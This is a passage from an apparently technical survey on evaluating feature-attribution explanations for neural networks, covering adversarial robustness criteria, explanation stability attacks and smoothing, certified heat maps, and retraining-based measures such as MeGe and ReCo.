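The main experiments used a network with 99% accuracy on MNIST, a pre-trained ResNet on ImageNet, and a text classifier with 71% accuracy on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions and answers in ten categories. All distances are in the l2 norm, and each score is an average over 100 random examples. The table shows the areas under the curves for six of the rankings. A larger area is better for the irrelevant set, and a smaller area is better for the relevant set.

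| Ranking | MNIST, irrelevant | MNIST, relevant | ImageNet, irrelevant | ImageNet, relevant | Yahoo!, irrelevant | Yahoo!, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 98.01 | 82.81 | 31.62 | 43.97 | 2.13 | 2.41 |
| Expected Gradients | 93.24 | 91.05 | 26.88 | 48.82 | 1.96 | 2.99 |
| Plain gradient | 88.00 | 91.72 | 27.13 | 45.53 | 1.97 | 2.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 85.98 | 91.97 | 26.01 | 46.28 | 1.86 | 3.14 |
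| SHAP | 75.48 | 101.49 | 18.25 | 60.02 | 1.81 | 3.34 |
| Random order | 64.44 | 193.75 | 17.98 | 56.11 | 1.71 | 7.64 |

Greedy-AS has the best score in every column, but some of its leads are small. On the relevant-set criterion for ImageNet, a t-test at the 95% level found no significant difference between Greedy-AS and the plain gradient. The reported t-tests don't cover Expected Gradients, the runner-up on MNIST, so the gap between 98.01 and 93.24 has no reported significance test. SHAP also does worse than a random order on the relevant-set criterion for ImageNet, which is another reason for caution.

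### Evidence from outside the metric

Greedy-AS directly optimises the quantities in that table. Kiourti and colleagues object that this biases the comparison, because Greedy-AS should rank first almost by construction. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that its success on their criteria is unsurprising, and they look for other evidence to support it.

Some support comes from a user study with 30 sentences from the text dataset and 30 participants with a background in computer science. The participants marked the five to seven words in each sentence that they thought most relevant to its correct category. Hsieh and colleagues treated the most frequently marked words as correct and scored each explainer's top five words against them. On mean average precision, which rewards ranking the correct words near the top, Greedy-AS scored 0.76, Expected Gradients 0.73, the plain gradient 0.71 and a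 random order 0.25. For the top word alone, Anchors scored highest, at 0.93, and Greedy-AS scored 0.83.

The study measures agreement with human intuition, which can differ from fidelity because a text classifier may rely on words that no person would pick. A more direct check resets the network's last layer to random values, which should change any explanation that depends on the model. After this reset, the Greedy-AS rankings had a correlation of 0.18 with the original ones, compared with 0.49 for leave-one-out, which removes one feature at a time.

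Greedy-AS also did well on Insertion and Deletion with random replacement values, with the best scores for both on MNIST and Yahoo! Answers and the best Insertion score on ImageNet. SHAP had the best Deletion score on ImageNet, at 143.27 against 219.52 for Greedy-AS (lower is better). Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP scored well there by highlighting meaningless pixels. The same concern applies to Greedy-AS, which is designed to search for easily exploited features, but they reply that the regions it highlights still look meaningful.

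### Do the criteria bound Insertion and Deletion?

Hsieh and colleagues suggest that these results arise because optimising the two thresholds can roughly be seen as optimising a lower bound on the Insertion and Deletion scores. Removal is one possible change to the input, so a prediction that survives the worst-case adversarial change should also survive removal.

That argument holds only if the removal changes the input by no more than the threshold. In the toy example with relevant set {x1}, the irrelevant-set threshold is 2. Replacing x2 and x3 with 0 changes the input by 2 in the l1 norm, and the model still predicts class 1. Replacing them with 5 changes the input by 8, and the predicted class changes even though x1 is still fixed.

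Removing pixels easily moves real images outside that radius too. The MNIST curves run from 5% to 45% of the pixels. If the horizontal axis counts percentage points, the area of 98.01 corresponds to an average threshold of about 2.5. Blackening seven fully white pixels moves an image by about 2.6, and filling half of an all-black image with random values moves it by about 11.

The argument has a second gap for Deletion, because a low relevant-set threshold shows that some small change to the relevant features alters the prediction, but removing them may be a different change. In the toy example, lowering x1 by slightly more than 0.5 changes the class, but replacing x1 with a baseline value of 1.5 doesn't. A higher lower bound is useful for Insertion, where a good explanation should score high, but a lower bound doesn't limit how high the Deletion score can be, and a good explanation should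 score low on Deletion.

The MNIST results also depend on the filler. With a black filler, Greedy-AS came sixth out of nine on Deletion, scoring 252 against SHAP's 66. The two kinds of test therefore tend to agree in some experiments, but they are not guaranteed to.

### Does the attack favour gradient-based explainers?

The plain gradient does well in Hsieh and colleagues' table for such a simple method. They suggest that it benefits from having no baseline value. Another possible reason is that projected gradient descent follows the gradient, so it can most easily exploit features with large gradients.

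A later study, *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021), shows the same pattern in text models. It applies the relevant-set criterion, which it calls "sensitivity", and compares it with comprehensiveness, the drop in score after deleting the relevant words. The table shows results for a BiLSTM, a type of text network, on Yelp reviews. VaPGD, the paper's own explainer, runs a projected gradient descent attack on the whole sentence and ranks each word by how far the attack moves its vector.

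| Explainer | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.780 | 12.394 |
| LIME | 0.378 | 12.504 |
| Plain gradient | 0.139 | 9.438 |
| VaPGD | 0.166 | 8.943 |
| Random order | 0.035 | 14.242 |

Integrated Gradients was the best explainer by comprehensiveness and among the worst by sensitivity, while VaPGD's rankings were nearly the reverse. The two explainers that scored best on sensitivity both rely on the same local gradients as the attack used to score them.

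But the adversarial criterion has an advantage when deletion destroys the structure of the input. Yin and colleagues also tested a dependency parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence depend on which others. In "I saw a cat with a telescope", for example, it has to attach "with" to either "saw" or "cat". Deleting words changed much of the parse, with a similarity of about 0.8 between the parser's outputs before and after. The similarity was about 0.95 for the small adversarial changes, so they were a more precise test of the one decision being explained.

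Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, avoid gradient-based attacks for this reason. Their attacks use only the model's outputs. They replace words with near-synonyms, misspell them, or swap details such as names and places. If the predicted class changes, the explanation should change too, so they compare the word rankings before and after the attack:

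distance = (1 − rank correlation) / 2

Identical rankings have a distance of 0 and reversed rankings a distance of 1. Manna and Sett present this as a necessary test, useful for rejecting unfaithful explainers. Passing it is weak evidence that an explainer is faithful, since one that ranks words at random would have an average distance of about 0.5.

### Attacks that miss

Fel and colleagues point out that an attack may find no adversarial example and so produce no score. If it finds one but misses the closest, the estimated threshold is too high, which makes an explanation look better than it is on the irrelevant-set criterion and worse than it is on the relevant-set criterion.

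Greedy-AS is especially vulnerable to this problem when it maximises the irrelevant-set threshold. It compares thousands of subsets and favours features that are associated with high estimates, and some of those estimates may be high only because the attack failed.

Running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance for each input reduces the error. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built such combinations to test whole models and compared them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 13 models with defences against adversarial examples. In the l2 norm, a combination limited to 4,000 passes through the network matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13. That many passes is practical for grading a finished explanation, but not for each of the thousands of subsets that Greedy-AS samples. The result is still an upper bound on the true smallest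 distance, because Scionis and colleagues can compare a combination only with the best result of all the attacks in their collection.

Even with a perfect attack, the score would depend on the model as well as the explanation. Kiourti and colleagues found that the relevant-set threshold was much lower for well-trained networks than for networks trained for only one or two passes through the data. They conclude that the metric mixes weaknesses of the explainer with weaknesses of the network. Thresholds from different models therefore can't be compared, though the problem matters less when all the explainers are tested on the same network and inputs, as in Hsieh and colleagues' experiments.

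### Unnatural inputs and trend-based tests

Small adversarial changes don't black out patches of the input, but the altered input may still be unlike anything in the training data. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection to Robustness-S and to every other test that alters inputs. The objection is less serious if an explanation should describe the function the model computes, because the model's behaviour on unnatural inputs is then evidence. If the explanation should instead describe how the model handles realistic data, a threshold found on unnatural inputs may be irrelevant.

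The evidence from He and colleagues comes mainly from tests that add or remove features. They report a problem they call random dominance, in which a random choice of features gets the best score. In one piece of computer code, deleting the 20% of words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered the model's score by 72%, while deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. A detector for unfamiliar inputs flagged 10% of the original CIFAR-10 images, but 64% of the images with their top features removed. They didn't run the same checks on Robustness-S, but SHAP scored worse than a random order on ImageNet, which suggests that Robustness-S may have a similar problem.

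As an alternative, they propose three trend-based tests. The tester creates a gradual change whose course is already known and checks whether the explanations follow it, instead of altering an input according to the explanation. Two of the tests use a backdoor, a trigger that the tester trains the model to associate with a chosen class. For small images, the trigger is a white 4-by-4-pixel square in one corner.

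- In the evolving-model-with-backdoor test, the tester saves copies of the model while it learns the backdoor. As the probability of the chosen class rises, the explanation should highlight more of the trigger.
- In the partial-trigger test, the model has already learned the backdoor, and the tester reveals between 10% and 100% of the trigger. The explanation should again highlight more of it as the probability rises.
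- The evolving-model test needs no backdoor. The tester saves copies of a model during ordinary training and compares how much its error changes from one copy to the next with how much the set of top features changes. Both should settle down together.

In each test, the score is the Pearson correlation between the two trends, where 1 is a perfect match. He and colleagues tested ten explainers. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.62 over the three tests. Occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time with a sliding square, averaged 0.71, as did a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over noisy copies of the input. LIME and a version of SHAP did worst on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes.

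They checked the tests on a model that had learned a misleading shortcut. Its training images showed aeroplanes against coasts and cats in bedrooms. The model classified 90% of images correctly from the background alone, but only 58% from the object alone, so a faithful explanation should highlight mostly background. The combined variant did better than plain Integrated Gradients on the trend tests and also matched the background more closely, with a similarity of 0.81 compared with 0.25.

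This independent support is useful, but it covers only one model and two explainers. The backdoor tests also assume the model learns at least some of the trigger's features, so He and colleagues recommend triggers that are easy to learn. But a bright square in a fixed position is probably easier for an explainer to find than the evidence behind an ordinary prediction. Other trigger patterns did give similar results, however.

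The trend-based tests need more computing time and storage than removal tests, and someone who uses another company's model rarely has the copies saved during its training. The trend-based tests also grade an explainer by its behaviour over a series of models or inputs, so a doctor with one patient's explanation can't use them to check whether it names the right symptoms. Robustness-S can be applied to a single prediction.

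## Does the explanation stay the same when the input barely changes?

An explanation can do well on an adversarial test for one input and then change completely for an almost identical input. Researchers who study explanation stability look for small input changes that alter the explanation, usually while the prediction stays the same, rather than changes that alter the prediction, as in Robustness-S.

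### Moving the heat map but not the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, turned this search into an attack. For a model f, an input x and an explanation Φ, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves:

maximise D( Φ(x), Φ(x + δ) ) such that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) = f(x)

D measures how much the two explanations differ, and the attacker can choose it to suit the goal:

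- The top-k attack lowers the scores of the k features that originally ranked highest.
- The mass-centre attack moves the heat map's centre of mass as far as possible.
- The targeted attack raises the scores inside a region that the attacker picks.

The attack works like projected gradient descent, except that its steps increase D. After 300 steps, it returns the altered input with the largest D among those that left the prediction unchanged.

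Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. They explained the predictions with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. Each pixel changed by at most 8, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Even random noise of this size pushed more than 70% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels out of the top 1,000. The attacks changed the explanations far more than noise did, though Integrated Gradients was the most robust of the three methods. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the targeted attack moved the highlighted area in all three heat maps to a cloud above the truck, while the network still predicted "trailer truck".

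Suppose a doctor uses a heat map of a tissue image to decide where to take a biopsy. If a change too small to see makes the heat map highlight a different region, while the model still classifies the image as malignant, she can't tell which region to sample. An attacker could also use such a change to draw her attention away from the tumour, and checking only the predictions would not reveal it.

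The attack works because the model's gradient changes from input to input. A small change δ to the input alters the gradient by roughly Hδ, where H is the matrix of the model's second derivatives. For a linear model H is zero, so every input has the same gradient. In a curved model with many input features, tiny changes to each feature can add up to a large change in the gradient.

### Two measures of stability

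Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure stability with a local Lipschitz estimate, the largest ratio between the change in the explanation and the change in the input:

L(x) = max over y within ε of x of ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖₂ / ‖x − y‖₂

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drop the division and call the result max-sensitivity:

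SENS(x) = max over y within r of x of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖

The one-feature network from earlier, whose output equals its input up to 1 and then stays flat, shows how max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate differ. If the explanation is the gradient, it drops from 1 to 0 within a radius of 0.1 around the input 0.99, so max-sensitivity is 1. The drop occurs at a distance of just over 0.01, so the Lipschitz estimate is about 1/0.01 = 100. At an input of 0.999, the Lipschitz estimate would be about 1,000, while max-sensitivity would still be 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 changes much less. Its score equals the network's output, so at 0.99 its max-sensitivity is 0.1 and its Lipschitz estimate is 1.

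Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity because it stays finite whenever the scores are bounded and they can estimate it by random sampling. But the samples may miss the nearby input that changes the explanation most, so the estimate can make an explanation look more stable than it is.

Neither measure has a value that counts as good in general. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use theirs only to compare explainers, and they found LIME and SHAP less stable than gradient-based methods. But gradients were also unstable. For one photograph of a bull mastiff, they found an almost indistinguishable copy with a very different gradient map, although the predicted probability changed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

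The distance between two score vectors may also not match the difference a person would notice. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues therefore measure the stability of the top k features instead.

Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* that researchers use "sensitivity", "robustness" and "stability" for overlapping ideas. Max-sensitivity, however, is unrelated to the relevant-set criterion that Yin and colleagues call "sensitivity". Changes to the model are a separate matter from changes to the input, and MeGe, a measure based on retraining, covers one kind of model change.

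### Smoothing the explanation

The simplest remedy is to average the explanation over many slightly altered copies of the input. SmoothGrad does this by adding random noise to the input and averaging the gradients. In the one-feature network, averaging the gradient over all inputs within 0.1 of 0.99 gives 0.55, because 55% of that interval lies below 1. This averaging reduces max-sensitivity from 1 to 0.5 and the Lipschitz estimate from 100 to 5.

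*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a bound on the Lipschitz constant of explanations from SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a variant of LIME. The constant is at most G/(2σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and G is an upper bound on the length of the model's gradient. Doubling σ halves the bound, regardless of the number of input features.

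### Training the model to have stable explanations

A developer can train a model so that its explanations change less. In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) add a penalty to the training loss for the largest change in the heat maps that an input perturbation within the given radius can cause.

They also show why this should protect the predictions. Suppose the scores in each class's heat map add up to the model's output for that class. An adversarial example that changes the class from y to t must lower the output for y relative to the output for t until t is at least level. The two maps have to change by at least as much as the outputs they add up to. The average l1 change in the two maps is therefore at least half the original gap between the outputs:

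½ ( ‖change in map for y‖₁ + ‖change in map for t‖₁ ) ≥ ½ ( f_y(x) − f_t(x) )

If no input within the radius changes the maps that much, no adversarial example exists there. Training only makes such changes harder to find, so it doesn't prove that none exist for a particular input.

The table shows results on a restricted version of ImageNet, using 200 test images and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The last column is the rank correlation between the heat maps before and after an attack on the explanation.

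| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Heat-map correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.0% | 4.0% | 0.673 |
| On adversarial examples | 79.0% | 7.0% | 0.884 |
| With heat-map penalty | 66.0% | 28.0% | 0.946 |

The penalty made both the predictions and the heat maps more robust, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 percentage points. The attack here was also about ten times stronger than the changes used in training. On MNIST, at the radius used in training, accuracy under attack was 89.0% with adversarial training and 79.0% with the penalty. The penalty did better only at larger radii.

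### Intervals for LIME and SHAP

LIME and the sampling version of SHAP can give different scores for the same input on two runs, because each run draws different altered copies. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) develops Bayesian versions of both that attach a credible interval to each score, a range that contains the score with a stated probability under the method's assumptions. If the interval is 0.1 to 0.5 for sneezing and 0.05 to 0.45 for headache, the doctor shouldn't put much weight on which one ranks higher. The method also estimates how many altered copies the explainer needs.

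These intervals describe the uncertainty about the explanation of one input. A narrow interval doesn't mean that a neighbouring input would have a similar explanation, because more sampling can narrow the interval without making the model smoother.

### What a certificate proves

None of these methods proves that an explanation is stable. A certificate does, within a stated radius. Earlier certificates usually bounded one number for the whole map, such as the overlap between the top k pixels before and after a change. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels:

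1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.15 to the image, 100 times.
2. Compute a heat map for each noisy copy, and label each pixel 1 if it is in the top K% and 0 otherwise.
3. Certify a pixel's label if a statistical test shows that its probability under the noise exceeds τ = 0.75. Otherwise, abstain.

The certified radius is R = σ·Φ⁻¹(τ). Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With these settings, R = 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10 in the l2 norm. The certified label's probability under the noise is above 0.75, and it stays above 0.5 if the image moves by less than R, so the label remains the majority label. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, which allows for a 0.1% risk that the 100 samples were misleading.

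The guarantee applies to the majority label over noisy copies, so the heat map of the original image could still change. The radius is also tiny. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1, an l2 change of 0.10 spread evenly over them changes each by about a fifteenth of one brightness level out of 255. A change of 8 levels to every value, the size used in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments, is about 120 times as large.

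Anani and colleagues tested 12 explainers on 100 images and five networks. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation offered the best balance of certified pixels, correct location and fidelity. Integrated Gradients had almost no certified pixels when computed at the input pixels.

### Stability that comes from the model

For removal-based explainers such as SHAP, Lin and colleagues prove a bound that needs no added noise:

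‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ g · h · ‖x − x′‖₂

The factor g depends on the model and on how the explainer fills in removed features. With a fixed baseline or marginal filling, g equals L, the model's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its output can change. With conditional filling, g is L + 2BM, where B is the largest magnitude of the model's output and M limits how fast the distribution of plausible fillers changes as the remaining features change. M is zero if the features are independent but can be large if some features nearly determine others, because a small change in one then alters the plausible values of the rest.

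The factor h depends on how the explainer combines the outputs. For d features, h is 2√d for Shapley values, Banzhaf values and leave-one-out, and √d for RISE.

Conditional filling therefore gives a weaker guarantee when the input changes, despite its advantage on unrealistic inputs. The developer can strengthen the guarantee for either kind of filling by making the model smoother. Lin and colleagues found that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, made Shapley values more stable on wine-quality data and MNIST.

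They acknowledge that the bounds are often too loose. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, h is 56. If L is 1 and the input moves by 0.1, the model's output can change by at most 0.1, but the bound allows the Shapley values to change by up to 5.6.

### Is a more stable explanation a better one?

As Yeh and colleagues acknowledge, a useless explainer that ignores its input gets the best possible max-sensitivity, zero. In Anani and colleagues' experiments, plain gradients at the last layer of one network similarly produced an almost constant grid pattern that earned very high certification rates. But when the image was a grid of four photographs, the certified pixels picked out the right photograph no better than chance.

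If a model's behavior changes quickly as the input changes, its explanations should too. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a gradient map correctly describes the network at both the original and the altered input, so the fragility lies in the network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reply that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to see every influence on a prediction, including background noise, but someone trying to learn about the disease behind a diagnosis needs the features that the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

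Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations. A robust model therefore already has stable explanations. For other models, smoothing makes the explanations more stable but can make them less faithful, and Tan and Tian prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad.

Yeh and colleagues had earlier found that both could improve together. They measure infidelity by using the scores to predict how the output will respond to a change δ, and averaging the squared error over many changes:

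infidelity = average over δ of ( Σ δᵢΦᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − δ)] )²

They prove that smoothing can lower infidelity if the explanation varies much faster than the model and the explanation's errors at neighbouring inputs partly cancel. On MNIST, smoothing cut the plain gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. The gains were smaller elsewhere, but neither measure got worse for any of the three explainers they smoothed.

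The one-feature network shows how both results can be true. The table gives the infidelity at an input of 0.99 when the input moves up or down with equal probability, by either 0.005 or 0.1.

| Explanation | Score | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity, ±0.005 | Infidelity, ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.00405 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.000005 | 0.002025 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.000025 | 0.00505 |

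The gradient is exactly right for tiny changes, and smoothing introduces an error. Smoothing halves the infidelity for larger changes that cross the bend at 1. The constant explanation is perfectly stable, but it is the worst in both cases.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also argues that the real tension is between fidelity at one point and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood. The choice of metric can therefore determine whether stabilising an explanation seems to help. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports that its stabilising method, MeTFA, made RISE slightly worse on Insertion and Deletion but clearly better on the paper's own robust versions of such metrics.

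## Does the explanation survive retraining the model on other data?

An explanation that stays the same when the input changes slightly may still depend on an accident of the training data. For example, a network might memorise one photograph of a panda and recognise it by a branch in the corner. A heat map that highlights the branch would be faithful, and slightly altered copies of the photograph might produce the same map. But a network trained without that photograph would probably not rely on the branch.

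Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How good is your explanation?*, test this by training the model without the input being explained. They call an explanation representative if it persists. If the heat map highlights the dark fur around the panda's eyes whether or not the model was trained on that photograph, other photographs probably support the same explanation. The first version was titled *Representativity and Consistency Measures for Deep Neural Network Explanations*, and later versions mostly call representativity "generalizability".

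The idea comes from algorithmic stability, a property of training procedures. A procedure is uniformly stable if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by at most one example, its error on any input x changes by no more than a small constant ξ:

| error at x after training on D − error at x after training on D′ | ≤ ξ

A stable training procedure doesn't depend heavily on any one example, which limits the gap between the model's errors on training data and on new data. Fel and colleagues apply the same idea to explanations, because two models can make the same prediction for different reasons. Their test changes which images the model is trained on but leaves the images whole, unlike ROAR, which retrains the model on images with pixels removed.

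### Training five models to compare their explanations

Applied literally, the idea would require a new model for every image. Fel and colleagues use a cheaper version, k-fold cross-training, with k = 5:

1. Split the images at random into five equal groups, called folds.
2. Train five models, each on four of the folds, and check that their accuracies are similar.
3. For each image, compute an explanation from the one model that didn't train on it and from each of the four that did.
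4. Measure the distance between the first explanation and each of the other four.

They don't compare two models that were both trained on the image, since overfitted models might agree on it trivially. They also don't compare explanations of different images. A panda's face can appear anywhere in a photograph, so whether two heat maps highlight the same pixels doesn't show whether the predictions were made for the same reason.

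The distance is 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is the Spearman rank correlation between the two sets of scores. Suppose one model's explanation ranks the patches of the earlier dog photograph as coat, collar, lawn, sky, and another's ranks them as collar, coat, lawn, sky. The correlation is 0.8, so the distance is 0.2. Unrelated rankings of many pixels have a distance close to 1. The absolute value has the odd effect that two exactly opposite rankings, whose correlation is −1, have a distance of 0, the same as identical rankings.

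### Calculating MeGe and ReCo

Fel and colleagues sort the distances into two sets, ignoring pairs in which both models are wrong. S= contains the distances for pairs of models that both classify the image correctly, and these distances should be small. S≠ contains the distances for pairs in which exactly one model is correct. These should be large, on the principle that one explanation shouldn't justify two contradictory decisions.

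Mean generalizability, or MeGe, measures representativity and uses only the first set:

MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance in S=)

If the distances in S= are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, their average is 0.233 and MeGe is 1/1.233, or about 0.81. Identical explanations would give a score of 1.

Relative consistency, or ReCo, measures how well a threshold γ separates the two sets:

ReCo = max over γ of ( TPR(γ) + TNR(γ) − 1 )

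TPR(γ) is the share of distances up to γ that come from S=, and TNR(γ) is the share of distances above γ that come from S≠. Suppose S≠ contains the distances 0.3 and 0.6. The possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold γ | TPR | TNR | TPR + TNR − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/1 | 2/4 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 3/4 | 1/1 | 0.75 |

ReCo is therefore 0.75. No distance is greater than 0.6, so a threshold of 0.6 would leave TNR undefined.

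The formulas labelled TPR and TNR compute predictive values, not the true positive rate and true negative rate that those names normally stand for. TPR here is the share of distances below the threshold that belong to S=, which is the positive predictive value. A true positive rate would be the share of S= that lies below the threshold. TNR is likewise the negative predictive value. With the usual rates, the best threshold in the example would be 0.2, and the score would be 0.67.

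The difference matters because predictive values depend on the sizes of the two sets. If each of the three distances in S= occurred ten times as often, as could happen with more accurate models, ReCo would rise from 0.75 to 0.97, while the score based on the usual rates would stay at 0.67. ReCo scores from models with different accuracies are therefore hard to compare, although Fel and colleagues intended ReCo to be independent of the model's accuracy.

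### Fidelity doesn't depend on the quality of the model

Fel and colleagues first checked whether the MeGe and ReCo scores fall when the models get worse. They added random noise to 5%, 10% or 30% of the layers in some networks, and trained others on data with the same percentages of wrong labels. They tested seven explainers on four image collections. Both scores fell as these percentages increased.

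In the noise test, if each of the five models receives its own random noise, their explanations will probably diverge regardless of what the models learned. Wrong labels are a more informative test, because a network can fit them only by memorising individual images. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that passing such checks is necessary for a useful metric but not enough to validate it.

µFidelity, the correlation between attribution scores and drops in output, hardly changed for the damaged ImageNet models. An explanation can accurately describe a bad model, so this isn't a fault in µFidelity. But a doctor can't conclude from a high score that the model has learned a general rule about the disease, because the explanation may faithfully describe a rule that the model would not have learned from a slightly different set of patients.

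### The best explainer changes with the dataset

The table shows the scores of five explainers on undamaged models. Each cell gives the MeGe score first and the ReCo score second, and higher is better for both. The ImageNet models were trained on 50 randomly chosen classes. EuroSAT contains satellite images, and Fashion-MNIST contains small grayscale images of clothes.

| Explainer | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | EuroSAT | Fashion-MNIST |
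|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.15 | 0.41 / 0.18 | 0.30 / 0.10 |
| Gradient × input | 0.50 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.09 | 0.41 / 0.23 | 0.90 / 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.36 / 0.02 | 0.46 / 0.15 | 0.42 / 0.18 | 0.36 / 0.13 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.34 / 0.35 | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.52 |
| RISE | 0.66 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.52 | 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.52 / 0.37 |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM and RISE had almost the same µFidelity, 0.69 and 0.67, but Fel and colleagues prefer RISE because its MeGe and ReCo scores are much better. On EuroSAT, however, RISE had the lowest MeGe of all seven explainers. Fel and colleagues conclude that the choice of explainer should depend on the model and the data.

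Under the published definition, MeGe can't fall below 0.5, because the distance 1 − |ρ| can't exceed 1. Many of these scores are lower, so the experiments must have used a different distance or scale. The scores can still be compared with one another, but a MeGe of 0.40 can't be converted back into an average rank correlation.

Multiplying an explanation by the input can also inflate MeGe. On Fashion-MNIST, the plain gradient scored 0.30, while the gradient multiplied by the input scored 0.90. Most of each picture is black background, where pixel values are zero, so multiplication gives those pixels a score of zero in every model. The rankings then agree over much of the image even if the models use different parts of the garment. Integrated Gradients, which also multiplies by the input when its baseline is black, scored 0.90. *Sparks of Explainability* describes such scores as artificially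 better.

An explainer could get a perfect MeGe by ignoring the model. An edge detector produces the same map for an image whichever network classifies it, so every distance is zero. But it gets the lowest possible ReCo, because no threshold can separate two sets of zeros. Readers therefore need to consider the two scores together.

ReCo has a different weakness, since models can reach opposite decisions from the same features. Suppose two models both diagnose flu mainly from temperature, but one uses a cutoff of 38.0 degrees and the other 38.5. They disagree about a patient at 38.2 degrees, and a faithful attribution may rank temperature first for both. ReCo would penalise the explanations for being similar, although they don't contradict each other.

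### Networks whose output can't change too fast

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does:

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖

Developers can build such a network by constraining every layer. Fel and colleagues compared 1-Lipschitz networks with ResNet-18, an ordinary image network, on CIFAR-10. Both kinds had accuracies of around 78%. These are the ReCo scores:

| Explainer | ResNet-18 | 1-Lipschitz |
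|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Plain gradient | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Gradient × input | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |

MeGe also rose for every explainer except Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it calls the benefit independent of the explainer. Some of the improvement may come from using a smaller, simpler network rather than from the Lipschitz constraint, because the 1-Lipschitz network had only three convolutional layers and ResNet-18 is much deeper.

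Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues matched the networks more closely in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2022), using the same number of layers and neurons. They also offer a reason why the gradient should be a good explanation. Suppose a network has one output, whose sign decides between two classes. If the output is 0.8 and can't change faster than the input, any input change that reaches the other class must have an l2 size of at least 0.8. The output's magnitude is therefore a proven lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example.

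They trained the networks with a loss based on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. For an ideal network that minimises this loss on well-separated classes, they prove that the bound is exact. The nearest point on the boundary between the classes is then

x − f(x) · ∇f(x)

Ideally, the gradient shows how to change the input as little as possible to reach the other class, though real networks only approximate this. In an ordinary network, it often points towards noisy changes that alter the prediction without changing anything a person would recognise.

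On ImageNet, the plain gradient's µFidelity with a zero baseline was 0.147 for the constrained network and 0.049 for the ordinary one. The gradient explanations also changed less between nearby inputs for the constrained network, with a rank-based distance of 0.60 compared with 0.74. But Grad-CAM's µFidelity was lower for the constrained network, at 0.048 compared with 0.068. These measures don't involve retraining, so they support the case for 1-Lipschitz networks but don't replicate the MeGe and ReCo result. Thomas Fel was an author of both papers.

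The constraint lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 75% to 67%, although a version with twice as many parameters reached 70%. It also made training take three to six times as long.

### The cost of retraining

Calculating MeGe requires access to the training data and training k models, which a hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually can't do. Even the developer learns about five models that each trained on 80% of the data, rather than the deployed model. The scores are also averages over many images. A new patient's record wasn't in the training data, so the developer can't compare models trained with and without it. The developer could still compare the five models' explanations for that patient, but this would be a different test.

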